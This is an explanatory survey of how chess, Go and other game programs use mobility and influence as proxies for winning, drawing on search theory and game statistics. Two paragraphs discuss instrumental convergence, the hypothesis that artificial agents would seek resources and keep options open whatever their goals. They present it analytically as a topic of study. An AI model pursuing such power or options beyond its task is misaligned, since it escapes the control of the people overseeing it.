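# Mobility, influence and flexibility as guides to winning in game-playing programs

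## How programs judge positions, and what counts as freedom of action

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or Othello. All but the simplest games have too many continuations for a program or a person to follow each one to the end. Players and programs therefore judge unfinished positions by proxies, which are quantities they pursue because they tend to go with winning. The most familiar proxy in chess is the piece count. Other proxies measure freedom of action. In chess and Othello, that means having more moves available than the opponent. In Go it means having stones that influence large open areas, and in strategy video games such as StarCraft it means having a growing economy, since income pays for a wider choice of armies later.

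### Looking ahead, and stopping

The possible courses of a game form a tree. The root is the current position, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and every path ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player.

Minimax search is the classic way to choose a move from such a tree. The program looks ahead, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives a small example in which White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program scores the nine resulting positions from White's point of view. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White should play the first. A very good position for White after either of the other two moves would make no difference, because Black would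 not choose the reply that leads to it. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the final positions in the same way, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does.

A program that could search every path to the end of the game would need nothing else, but there are far too many paths. With *w* legal moves at each turn, a search *d* plies deep ends in *w*^*d* positions. Shannon put the typical number of legal moves in chess at about 30, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10^120. A machine checking one of these variations every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Looking only three moves ahead for each side means about a billion positions. Later programmers found ways to skip branches that cannot affect the answer, and hardware became much faster,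 so programs can search deeper, but they still cannot follow every path to the end.

The program stops searching at some point and applies an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position without playing the game out from it. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this pairing of search and evaluation from the 1950s to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A few games have an exact evaluation function. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, the player about to move will lose against correct play if the pile sizes, written in binary one under another, have an even number of ones in every column. A program with that rule needs to look only one move ahead. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that one exists. Chess players have maxims instead, which he saw as claims about how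 to evaluate positions, with "only a kind of statistical validity".

Stopping early also causes errors. The best known is the horizon effect, described in *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess program of the same name that learned its evaluation function. When a search cuts every branch at the same depth, the score leaves out whatever happens just past the cut-off. If the last move searched is White taking a queen, White appears to be a queen ahead, though Black recaptures on the next move. Searching deeper only moves the cut-off, so the problem remains. Shannon's remedy was to follow captures and checks until the position settles down, and only then evaluate it. Search therefore deals with immediate threats, while the evaluation function has to measure advantages that will outlast the moves searched.

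### Material, mobility, influence and territory

In chess, the largest part of the score is material, usually the sum of fixed values for the pieces a player has. Shannon used the traditional values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Mobility is the number of moves available to a player, often minus the opponent's number. Shannon treated some familiar advice, such as putting rooks on open files (columns without pawns in the way), as a special case of the general principle that the side with more mobility has the better game, other things being equal.

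In Go, players place stones on the intersections of a grid and never move them. Nearly every empty point is a legal move for both sides, so counting moves would be almost useless for judging a position. Freedom of action therefore takes a different form. The *Computer Go Glossary* defines territory as an area that one player surrounds and controls. Its empty points are enclosed so firmly that they will count for that player at the end of the game. Influence is the power of stones over nearby areas that are not yet anyone's territory.

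The developers of GNU Go, a free Go program, turned these ideas into numbers. Each living stone is a source of influence that spreads outwards and weakens with distance. On an empty board, a source of strength 100 contributes about 33 at the next point along a line, then 11, then 3, then 1. Other stones and solid connections block the flow. Where White's total influence at a point is *w* and Black's is *b*, the program's first guess at who will own the point is

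((*w* − *b*) / (*w* + *b*))³

which runs from −1 (surely Black's) to +1 (surely White's). With 30 against 10 the value is only 0.125, while 30 against 1 gives about 0.82, so the program treats a contested point as worth very little even when one side leads there. Several corrections follow, among them a reduction where both influences are weak, with allowance for how much easier territory is to claim in a corner than in the centre. The program also has an intermediate category, the *moyo*, for places where territory will easily form if the opponent does nothing about it. Influence in this scheme has no value of its own. It is a forecast of points.

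### Shannon's formula, with an example

Shannon offered the following evaluation function for chess, as an illustration:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's, and the dots show where further terms can be added. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn: doubled, backward and isolated. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king is worth 200, more than everything else combined, so that the sum accounts for checkmate. Each legal move is worth 0.1, so ten extra moves balance one pawn. Shannon called these weights rough estimates, and later programmers tuned their own.

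The Smith-Morra Gambit, an opening in which White gives up a pawn to bring pieces out quickly, shows how the terms trade off. After 1 e4 c5 2 d4 cxd4 3 c3 dxc3 4 Nxc3, White has six pawns to Black's seven, and the other pieces are level. Neither side has a weak pawn of the kinds in the formula. If one counts each side's moves as though it were that side's turn, White has 45, of which the queen alone has 13. Black has 21, and 14 of those are pawn moves; neither of Black's bishops can move at all. The formula gives

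f(P) = −1 + 0.1 × (45 − 21) = +1.4

and so White, a pawn down, comes out well ahead.

If Black now makes one quiet move, pushing the king's pawn from e7 to e6, this opens diagonals for a bishop and the queen, and Black's count rises from 21 to 31. The score falls to −1 + 1.4 = +0.4. That is a drop of a full pawn in a single ply, while Black's extra pawn is still on the board. A mobility score taken when the search stops can therefore overstate a lead that is about to shrink.

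Shannon's longer list of features also had a heading for "commitments, attacks and options", separate from mobility. It covered pieces that have to stay where they are because they guard something. A knight in that situation may have eight legal moves that would all be mistakes, but a plain count of moves still includes all eight.

### Different ways to count moves

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, followed Shannon in counting legal moves, which he called the "degrees of freedom" of a position. A player in check must deal with it at once and rarely has more than three or four ways to do so, so any check sharply lowers that player's count. Slater took this as the reason why a series of checks is so dangerous. It can also mislead a program, which may keep giving checks that lower the opponent's count for one move but achieve nothing and scatter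 its own pieces.

*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021) lists measures from Ludii, a software system for playing many different games. Two of these are mobility, the number of legal moves, and "influence", the number of legal moves with distinct destinations. If two rooks can go to the same empty square, that counts as two moves for mobility but one for influence. Ludii's use of "influence" has little to do with influence in Go.

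Some chess programs count the squares that each piece attacks or defends, whether or not it could legally move there. For example, a knight pinned between its own king and an enemy rook cannot legally move, but it may still attack as many as eight squares. It also still restricts the opponent in some ways, such as by preventing the enemy king from moving to those squares.

A piece would be lost on many of the squares it can reach, so other programmers count only the safe ones. In *Safe mobility?*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, one contributor leaves out squares that an enemy pawn covers, which takes little computation. He had also tried leaving out squares covered by any less valuable enemy piece, but found that this did not help his program. Safe mobility is closer to what a player would mean by having options, but it takes more computing time, which leaves less for search.

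All these counts look one move ahead. A broader measure is the number of different states a player could reach within *n* moves. This is smaller than the number of move sequences, because different orders often lead to the same state. In chess, for example, 1 d4 d5 2 c4 and 1 c4 d5 2 d4 produce identical positions. The broader measure can also differ sharply from a one-move count, since a piece at the end of a narrow corridor has one move now but perhaps dozens of reachable squares a few moves later. In a game with an opponent, what a player can reach also depends on what the other side does in between. GNU Go has a roughly similar measure for groups of stones in danger. It takes the points exactly four steps away along paths clear of enemy groups, gives each a value based on the strength of the enemy's influence there, and adds up the values. The developers acknowledge that it mostly errs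 on the optimistic side.

Theorists who write about options also usually mean reachable states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a definition by Alexander Turner and colleagues. One state offers at least as many options as another if the set of futures reachable from it contains a copy of the set reachable from the other, allowing for a relabelling of the states. The definition does not require the extra futures to be good. A legal-move count likewise ignores whether the moves are good, and the safe-square count is an attempt to correct this.

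### One's own options and the opponent's

Mobility enters Shannon's formula only as the difference ΔM, White's moves minus Black's. White therefore gains exactly as much from three new moves as from taking three away from Black. Each side starts a chess game with 20 legal moves. In the gambit above, White's count had risen by 25 and Black's by one, so White's lead of 24 came entirely from White's own added moves. The formula treats this much the same as a check that cuts the opponent from 30 moves to 3, which shifts the difference by 27 without giving the checking player any more freedom.

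Slater leaned towards the second kind of gain. He described checkmate as the point where the opponent's degrees of freedom fall to zero, and suggested that a program which maximised the mobility difference might play tolerable strategic chess. But leaving the opponent with no legal move wins only if their king is also in check. Otherwise it is stalemate, and the game is a draw.

Dividing one player's move count by the other's, like subtracting them, combines the effect of having more moves with that of leaving the opponent fewer. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) tests a training reward named cumulative mobility, which divides the winner's average number of available moves in a finished game by the loser's. If the winner averages 40 moves and the loser 20, the ratio is 2. Ten more moves for the winner would raise it to 2.5, and ten fewer for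 the loser would raise it to 4. A program trained on that reward has a stronger incentive to restrict an opponent who already has few moves than to increase its own options.

Option preservation means choosing actions that leave more useful actions or outcomes available to oneself later. In a two-player game with one winner, whatever hurts one player helps the other, so restricting the opponent can help even if a player's own options have no special value. That reason for restricting others does not apply outside such games. Evidence that the difference in mobility between players predicts winning could therefore reflect either the value of a player's own options or the value of restricting the opponent's.

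### Why might freedom of action predict winning?

If players with more moves do win more often, the reason may be that the future is uncertain, and a player with more options is more likely to have a good one when it is needed. Slater speculated along these lines that the same advantage might appear in many games, "from draughts to war". The reason may instead lie in the rules of particular games. Chess ends with a trapped king, and in Othello a player with few moves may have to make a bad one, because passing is not allowed while any legal move remains. The causation may also run backwards. A player who has just won a rook has more moves because of the extra rook, and would probably have won anyway. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, an article on chess evaluation, accepts that several definitions of mobility correlate strongly with winning but disputes that mobility is fundamental.

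Instrumental convergence is the claim that artificial agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or keeping their options open. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which Thorstad quotes, these goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim that these goals are useful from the claim that agents will pursue them, since an agent may decline to pursue something that would help it, as most people decline to rob banks. Games bear mainly on the first claim, and each game taken alone has a single final goal.

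Several kinds of evidence help show how well mobility works as a guide to winning. Mathematical results can show under what assumptions an extra option cannot hurt. Game records show whether mobility and winning go together, though not which causes which, while the teaching of masters provides exceptions and the reasons for them. By tuning the weights in an evaluation function, programmers learn how much mobility adds beyond material and search. Networks trained on games against themselves offer a check on human habit, because they are not programmed to favor mobility. Experiments across hundreds of games vary the rules and the ways of winning, which comes closer to varying the goal. Agents whose only aim is to gain options show how well a player can do by pursuing options alone.

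## Why more moves should help, and when they do not: the mathematical results

If a player can choose freely among the available moves and can see where each one leads, the position is worth as much as the best of those moves. Adding another move cannot make the best one worse, so an extra option never hurts, provided that everything else in the game stays the same.

A mobility count, by contrast, compares positions that offer different moves. A player with three good moves is better off than a player with thirty bad ones, so mobility can only work as a guide if longer lists tend to contain better moves. The theory of why this might be so began with an experiment in which a chess program was given only the rules of the game.

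### Playing chess with random scores

Beal and Smith (1994) had a program run an ordinary minimax search, but gave the positions at the end of the search random numbers instead of evaluations. When it searched one ply deep, the program played random moves, but its play rapidly became stronger as the search got deeper.

A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which could have explained the improvement. In a forum discussion (Ras, Isenberg and Claessens, *random evaluation perturbation factor*), Isenberg describes how the experimenters controlled for this. The opponent searched to the same depth, so it found the same mates, but it scored all other final positions as zero and chose its move at random. It lost badly, and did worse the deeper the two programs searched.

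This happens because the lowest of many random numbers tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, and the highest tends to be higher. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest of two is on average 1/3, the lowest of four is 1/5 and the lowest of twenty is 1/21.

Suppose that White has two possible moves and the program looks two plies ahead. Move A leaves Black two replies, and move B leaves four. The program gives each of the six resulting positions a random score from White's point of view, and assumes that Black will choose the lowest score available. White therefore avoids the move that can lead to the lowest of the six scores. Each position is equally likely to have the lowest score, so that position follows move B with probability 4/6, and White plays the more restrictive move A two-thirds of the time. In general, if A leaves *r* replies and B leaves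 *s*, White plays A with probability *s*/(*r* + *s*). For example, if a check leaves Black 2 replies and a quiet move leaves 20, White plays the check with probability 10/11.

A third ply adds White's next move to the search. Suppose that A leaves Black two replies, each followed by three possible White moves, while B leaves Black three replies, each followed by two White moves. Both lead to six final positions. If the search considered only Black's replies, White would choose A 60% of the time. Including White's next move raises the figure to about 75%, because White can take the highest of three scores after A but only the highest of two after B. The search therefore favours lines in which White has many choices and Black has few, even though it doesn't count moves.

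The chess programmer H. G. Muller sees this as hedging. In *Adding a random small number to the evaluation function*, he writes that a player with many continuations does not depend on a single line that may turn out badly. On this view, the random scores represent a player's ignorance of which positions are good, and a player has more reason to prefer a long list of moves when it knows less about them.

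Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, a reply to a reader's question, pointed out that an ordinary mobility term counts moves only where the search stops, while random scores respond to the number of choices at every depth. He guessed that random scores might do better than a move count in very deep searches. He also expected the effect in nearly all games that people like to play. Go was a difficult case, because the number of moves falls steadily and is almost the same for both players. Beal suggested adding the number of captured stones to the random score, but had not tried it.

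Estimates of how well a program can play this way vary. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, discovered the effect by accident, as he discusses in the thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, where he posts as bob. He had built a very weak setting into Crafty, with an evaluation that was 99% random, and learned that it had climbed above 1750 on a rating list, roughly the rating of a good club player. He put the strength of a bare search with random scores at about 1800, with Crafty's full search and evaluation worth another 1,000 points. His test was less careful than Beal and Smith's, since Crafty could still recognise checkmates and draws. Others doubted the figure, and one contributor to the thread who tested random scores found that his program soon gave away its pieces.

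Hyatt also explained why a program with random scores should tend to keep its pieces. A player who loses a queen also loses all the queen's moves, and so has fewer chances of a high score. This makes the experiment harder to interpret, since the program's extra moves may come from having extra pieces.

### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner (1995) showed mathematically that a two-ply random search plays better chess than a one-ply search if moves are better the more they restrict the opponent. *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (Levene and Fenner, 2001) extended the analysis to searches of any depth.

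The central idea is domination. One White move dominates another if it is at least as good for White's relative mobility at every later level of the search, meaning that Black has no more moves than after the other move at levels where Black is to move, and White has no fewer at levels where White is to move. The domination is strict if the number of moves differs at one or more levels. The domination theorem states that if one move strictly dominates another, a random search is more likely to choose the dominating move.

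The proof rests on a short calculation. Let *x* be the probability that a position scores no more than some number *s*. If White can choose among *m* such positions, White's best score is no more than *s* only if all *m* scores are, which has probability *x*^*m*. If Black has *q* replies, each of which gives White a choice of that kind, the probability that Black can hold White to *s* or less is

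1 − (1 − *x*^*m*)^*q*

Increasing *m* lowers this probability, which is good for White, and increasing *q* raises it. Levene and Fenner apply the formula repeatedly to work back from the final positions to the current one. They then show that changing the number of moves at any one level in White's favour makes White's first move more likely to be chosen.

The three-ply example above is also theirs. Move A strictly dominates move B because it leaves Black two replies instead of three and then gives White three moves instead of two. If the only possible scores are 1 and 2, there are 4,096 ways to score the twelve final positions. A is a best move in 3,691 of them and B in 2,283. These add up to more than 4,096 because the moves often tie.

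The theorem assumes that the tree after each White move is level-regular, meaning that all positions at the same depth have the same number of moves. Chess trees are not level-regular, since one Black reply may be a check that leaves White three legal moves, while another leaves thirty-five. Levene and Fenner defend the assumption as a way of averaging the number of moves at each level, and consider it roughly true of Go. It is at least more realistic than the uniform trees theorists had often used, which have the same number of moves in every position and so give a random search no reason to prefer any move. Beal (1999) recalls in *The Nature of Minimax Search* that the first models of this sort, including his own, predicted that searching deeper would make a program's judgements slightly worse, when in practice it nearly always made them better.

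Domination is also a strict condition, because many moves give a player more freedom at one level and less at another. Levene and Fenner change their example so that B leaves Black one reply instead of three. Now B restricts Black more, but A still leaves White more choice, so neither dominates. If there are only two possible scores, the search is slightly more likely to choose A. With three or more, it is more likely to choose B, and does so about 55% of the time when the scores are so finely graded that ties almost never happen. The theorem does not cover such cases, and Levene and Fenner left open the problem of finding a broader measure that does. They conjectured that it would involve a ratio between the product of White's numbers of moves at each level and the product of Black's.

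The theorem also does not explain why Beal and Smith's program improved with depth, because it compares two moves in a search of fixed depth. To explain that, Levene and Fenner had to assume further that every move is either good or bad, and that at the levels a deeper search adds, good moves leave White with much more choice than bad ones and Black with much less. Under this assumption, they proved that a program searching at least two plies deeper is the stronger player. They could not settle whether one extra ply is enough.

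These results prove that a random search selects for mobility, but not that mobility wins games. Levene and Fenner treat that as a separate "mobility assumption", that a move by White is better the more it restricts Black's choices and the less it restricts White's later ones. They consider this reasonable for many games, including chess and Othello, and cite Dap Hartmann's finding that chess grandmasters with more moves available won more often. But whether the assumption holds depends on the rules of the game, and even in chess it fails in some positions.

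### Zugzwang and the value of a free move

Zugzwang is a position in which a player would be better off passing but must move. For example, White may have a king on d6 and a pawn on e7 against a Black king on e8, with White to move. White has six legal moves, all with the king, and none of them wins. Moving to e6 leaves Black with no legal move, which is a draw by stalemate. Any other move leaves the pawn unprotected, and Black takes it. If White could pass, Black's only legal move would be king to f7. White would then play king to d7 and promote the pawn on the next turn.

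Here White has six moves to Black's one, but this lead is worthless. The result at the start of this section still holds, because White would win if given one more option, the right to pass.

*6 man Chess and Zugzwangs*, a study of chess endings, discusses positions like this one, in which whoever has to move gets a worse result than if it were the other player's turn. It proposes defining them using a "null move", which hands the turn to the opponent and changes nothing else. Zugzwang also occurs in games between strong players. *The horizon problem*, from the University of Vermont, gives a position from a 1971 game between Bobby Fischer and Mark Taimanov. Taimanov's king was the only piece protecting his knight, so moving the king would lose the knight, and moving the knight would let Fischer's pawn advance towards promotion.

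Most chess programs nevertheless use null-move pruning, which assumes that having the move is an advantage. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) describes the technique in detail. Suppose the program has found that Black can hold White to a score of +1 by choosing a different line earlier. It then reaches a new position with White to move. Before looking at White's moves, the program lets White pass and runs a shallower search to see what Black can do with the free turn. If White still scores +1 or better, a real move should do at least as well. Black would therefore avoid this position, and the program can stop examining it. The program does not try this when White is in check, because after a pass Black could capture the king.

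How much work this saves depends on how much shallower the extra search is. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu ran searches ten plies deep on 138 test positions. With the extra search reduced by one ply, the program examined 11 billion positions in total. Reducing it by two plies cut this to 1.9 billion, and by three plies to 0.9 billion. The larger reductions also caused some mistakes. The program solved 71 of the test positions with a one-ply reduction and 65 with a three-ply reduction.

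The reasoning fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any real move. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but common in endings where a player has only a king and pawns, so programs usually switch off null-move pruning there. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu instead suggest that when the null move indicates the program can stop, it should still search the real moves, one ply less deeply than usual. If none of them does as well as passing, the position is a zugzwang, and the program searches it again at full depth. With a three-ply reduction, this method solved 71 test positions and examined 1.4 billion positions in the process. The tests left out positions where either side had only a king and pawns, so this success did not come from detecting zugzwang in pawn endings.

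The success of null-move pruning is good evidence that in chess at least one legal move is nearly always better than passing, but not that having thirty moves is better than having twenty. Plaat considers the technique good only where there is no zugzwang, so it would work poorly in a game where zugzwang is common.

### Stalemate and losing chess

Slater suggested that a program could play by maximising its lead in mobility, but counting the opponent's legal moves does not distinguish checkmate from stalemate. Suppose White has a king on g6 and a queen on f1, and Black has only a king on h8. Moving the queen to f8 leaves Black in check with no legal moves, so White wins. Moving it to f7 also leaves Black with no legal moves, but Black is not in check, so the game is a draw.

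Now suppose that Black also has a pawn on a5. After the queen moves to f7, Black's only legal move is to push the pawn to a4. The queen then checkmates on g7. Black has an extra pawn and an extra legal move, but loses instead of drawing. The extra option hurts because it also changes the rest of the game, by removing the draw by stalemate.

In losing chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins, and a player who can capture must do so. Open lines therefore give a player more moves but also give the opponent more ways to force captures. In ordinary chess, White often begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, to e4, which opens lines for the queen and a bishop and raises White's number of legal moves from 20 to 30. If White does this in losing chess, Black can reply by moving a pawn to b5, which leaves White with only one legal move, capturing the pawn with the bishop.

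One part of the mobility assumption can therefore hold while the other fails. In losing chess, restricting the opponent is still useful because that is how a player forces captures, but a player's own freedom can be a liability. A player who has got rid of every piece has no moves and has won. There are also games in which programs do best with a negative weight on mobility.

### Nim, where both players have the same moves

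In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Both players have the same legal moves in any position, so the difference in mobility is always zero and cannot predict the winner. The total number of legal moves, which equals the number of matches left, does not predict the winner either. The player to move has two legal moves with either one pile of two matches or two piles of one, but wins from the first position by taking both matches and loses from the second because the opponent takes the last match.

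Restricting the opponent can be the wrong plan. From piles of 5 and 3, the winning move is to take two from the larger pile, leaving 3 and 3. The player can then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other pile and take the last match. Taking the whole pile of 5 leaves the opponent with three legal moves instead of six, but one of them is to take all three matches and win. A two-ply random search choosing between these two moves would pick the losing one two times in three, by the same calculation as in the chess example.

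In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether a program could learn Nim through self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go. In an impartial game such as Nim, both players always have the same moves available. The program used a fairly small neural network to suggest moves and predict who would win, and those predictions guided its search. They trained it first on five piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 matches, then on six and seven piles. Since Nim has an exact rule for who is winning, they could check each prediction.

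| Piles at the start | Possible positions | Correct predictions of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

With seven piles, the network's choice of moves was also close to random.

Zhou and Riis trace the difficulty to parity, or whether a number is odd or even. Nim's exact rule depends on the parity of each binary column, so changing a single digit can reverse the answer. If one pile is hidden, the remaining piles may not show who is winning. In chess or Go, by contrast, a player who sees only part of the board can still guess who is winning better than chance. Proxies such as material and mobility rely on such partial information.

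Similar patterns occur in parts of chess, especially in endings where the result depends on who runs out of harmless moves first. Zhou and Riis tried one such position on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network initially gave a losing pawn move a 50% probability of being best and the winning move 21%, but the program found the winning move after searching a few positions. In another position, from a game against the program Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions.

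## Do players with more moves win more often? Statistics from recorded games

The domination theorem shows that a random search favours mobility, but not that mobility helps players win. In 1950 the British psychiatrist Eliot Slater looked for evidence that it does by counting legal moves in master chess games for his paper *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*. The games came from five tournaments (St Petersburg 1914, New York 1916, London 1922, Hastings 1922 and Kecskemét 1927) and two matches, Capablanca against Alekhine in 1927 and Alekhine against Euwe.

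### Slater's study

Slater first took 78 games that ended in a win by move 40, and averaged each side's number of legal moves as the games went on. Both averages rose while the players brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The eventual winners had more moves than the losers, and their lead kept growing. Some of that growth is unsurprising, since one player in a short, decisive game has often won material well before the end, and extra material brings extra moves.

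Slater's second test dealt with this problem by using only games that reached move 20 with neither player ahead in material. He wrote f(P) for the value of a position, as Shannon did, but meant its average result and not a score in pawns. If White won *w* of the games with that kind of position, Black won *b* and *d* ended in draws, then

f(P) = (*w* − *b*) / (*w* + *d* + *b*)

which runs from −1 to +1. The results lay close to a straight line:

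f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

M is White's lead in legal moves at move 20. Slater prints it as a plain difference but adds that it also runs from −1 to +1, so he presumably divided the difference by the two players' total. If White has 40 moves and Black 32, then M is 8/72, or about 0.11, and f(P) is 0.27, the same value Slater found for White being a pawn ahead at move 20. By this calculation, eight extra moves are worth a pawn to White. An extra pawn for Black had a value of −0.21, which works out to about 13 extra moves for Black. Shannon's rough estimate of ten moves per pawn falls between the two.

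The number of games used for the line is uncertain. Slater gives it as 380, all with level material. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions 350 master games, but one player had won material by move 20 in 98 of them, which would leave only 252 level games. The 350 may have been part of a larger collection. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility* page gives 350 as the number of level games, which matches neither of Slater's statements.

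Slater also measured how well M at move 20 predicts whether a game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. He put the error at 89 points per hundred games for random predictions, 63 for predictions from mobility, and 55 for predictions from mobility and material together. He probably counted one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking it for a loss, because random guesses among three equally common results would then score 89, whereas counting one point for every wrong prediction would give 67. If so, mobility removed 29% of the error, and mobility and material together removed 38%.

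Slater called this efficiency "rather low", but doubted that anyone could improve on it much, because players often fail to win winning positions. According to Alekhine's notes on tournament games, the players' later mistakes accounted for almost 40 points per hundred, so even a perfect judge of the position at move 20 would have made many wrong predictions.

Mobility also correlated at 0.83 with control of space, which Slater defined as the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player can stop the opponent from using for at least one move. He concluded that the two concepts are nearly identical, but this correlation leaves almost a third of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. He also speculated that mobility would matter in draughts, in other games and even in war, but he had less evidence for this because all his data came from chess.

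### How much the number of moves varies

Counts of legal moves by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot help readers judge the size of these leads. For the original 1946 Dutch edition of *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965), he counted the legal moves in 350 positions, most of them from a collection of games by the master Siegbert Tarrasch. The average was 20 at the start, about 40 around move 17, and 20 again by about move 65. A fair comparison between players therefore has to count both players' moves at the same stage of the game, as Slater's did.

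The number of legal moves varies widely even at the same stage of the game. Among 40 positions from moves 21 to 25, a quarter had fewer than 32.5 legal moves and a quarter had more than 42.5, so a lead of eight moves is probably not unusual. White averaged 38.1 moves in these positions and Black 37.9. In a separate sample of 1,000 master games from the late nineteenth century, White won 422 and Black 322. White therefore won more often in the second sample but had no clear lead in mobility in the first, although 20 positions for each side are too few to rule one out. De Groot did not compare the mobility of winners and losers.

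He also left out positions in which a player was in check, because checks distort the averages. In the games of one 1938 tournament, a player was in check in about one position in 21 and typically had three or four legal moves. If White has 35 moves at move 20 and Black, in check, has 4, Slater's line gives f(P) = 1.40, which is higher than the value for a certain win. The line can therefore only work for moderate leads. Slater does not mention how he treated checks.

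### More moves, or more pieces?

Dap Hartmann's 1987 study of 60,177 positions found that grandmasters with more moves won more often. Positions from the same game share one result, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent positions would. At about 80 plies a game, the study's positions would amount to roughly 750 complete games.

Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, averaged the number of legal moves in 2,977 games from the 2021 world rapid and blitz chess championships, separately for White's wins and Black's wins. The winner usually ended up with more moves. White had more at first, but in the games Black won, Black overtook White at about ply 30. Barthelemy gives two possible reasons for the winner's lead. The winner may have more pieces or, in high-level games, where the number of pieces is usually equal, better-placed ones. He did not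 restrict the averages to games with equal material, so they cannot separate these explanations.

In one of his examples, a 2022 game between Mchedlishvili and Van Foreest, Black gave up a rook for a knight. Black recaptured with a pawn that had been blocking Black's bishop, which increased the bishop's available moves from three to seven. Black lost material but gained mobility, and went on to win. One game chosen as an illustration cannot show how often such a trade succeeds.

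*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using 200,000 positions from a database of strong players' online games. According to the program Stockfish, the player to move was ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns in half of the positions and behind by the same margin in the other half. Language models wrote short programs that tested each position for some feature, such as having more legal moves than the opponent. Press and Golubev measured how much more often each feature occurred in the winning positions than in the losing ones.

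| Feature of the player to move | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More material | 56.1 |
| More legal moves | 14.7 |
| At least five more legal moves | 13.0 |
| More attacks on squares next to the enemy king, by two or more | 12.0 |
| Level material, and much greater mobility for the pieces other than pawns | 9.0 |
| Fewer moves that put the moving piece at risk, as a share of all moves | 4.8 |

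A gap of 14.7 points would arise if, for example, the player to move had more legal moves in 57.7% of winning positions and 43% of losing ones. Material separates winning from losing positions far better. The player to move had more material in 61.5% of the winning positions and only 5.5% of the losing ones, so some of the gap for legal moves must also come from material.

The row for level material excludes that explanation, and mobility still distinguishes winning positions from losing ones. The gap is 9.0 points out of a possible 38.5 at most, because no more than 38.5% of the winning positions can have had level material. A feature's gap cannot exceed the percentage of winning positions that have it, so rare features have small gaps, which makes the last row hard to compare with the others. The feature in that row is related to the safe-square count, and its programmed test also requires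 that the opponent has no capture winning more material than the player to move can win.

Press and Golubev labelled positions with Stockfish's evaluations instead of game results, so a mistake 30 moves later cannot change a position's label. But their figures show how mobility relates to those evaluations, and only indirectly how it relates to winning.

Only Slater's line and this last comparison hold material level, and mobility keeps some predictive value in both. Even there, the control for material is imperfect. A rook and a pawn have the same value in points as a bishop and a knight, but not the same number of moves. A player with level material may also be about to win a piece, and the lead in moves may come from the same well-placed pieces that make the capture possible.

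### Many moves but few good ones

Barthelemy also looked for positions with only one good move, by comparing Stockfish's scores for the best and second-best moves. In the second game of the 2023 world championship match, Ding Liren, playing White, had 35 legal moves at move 13. The best was a pawn capture, which Stockfish scored at +0.19 pawns. The second-best scored −0.58, so the other 34 moves all gave Black the better position. Ding chose one that scored −0.65 and lost the game.

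To see how common such positions are, Barthelemy measured the gap between the two best moves in about 100 blitz games and about 100 games between programs, leaving out exchanges of pieces, where the best reply is often to recapture. Small gaps were the most common, but each doubling of the gap made it only about 3.6 times rarer, in both human and computer games.

Barthelemy (2024) later measured the tension in a position in *Fragility of Chess positions*. He treated the pieces as points in a network and linked two pieces if one attacks or defends the other. A piece scores highly if it lies on many of the shortest chains of links between other pieces, so capturing it might set off a series of exchanges. A position's fragility is the sum of these scores for all pieces under attack. Across 20,685 games, mostly by famous players, fragility typically peaked around move 16. The attacked piece with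 the highest score at the peak was a pawn in about 60% of games and a knight in about 20%.

Fragility peaks at almost the same time as de Groot's count of legal moves, at about move 17. Players therefore tend to have the most moves at about the stage when a single exchange can change the position most. In a sample of 1,000 games, Stockfish's scores before the peak averaged about 0.3 pawns in White's favour, with a spread of about 0.7, and large leads for either side usually came later. This does not prove that the peak is a turning point, because leads tend to grow as a game goes on anyway. Fragility also does not predict the winner, since it adds up the tension on both sides. The timing of the peak may help to explain Slater's high error rates, because his counts at move 20 came only a few moves after it, when much of the game was still undecided.

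### Does mobility cause the win?

*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* records the responses of MacDonald, Stumpers and Alan Turing at the 1950 symposium where Slater presented his results. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that players should therefore try to maximise it. He suggested that this would be like noticing that successful men have more laundry, and then trying to succeed by having more shirts washed.

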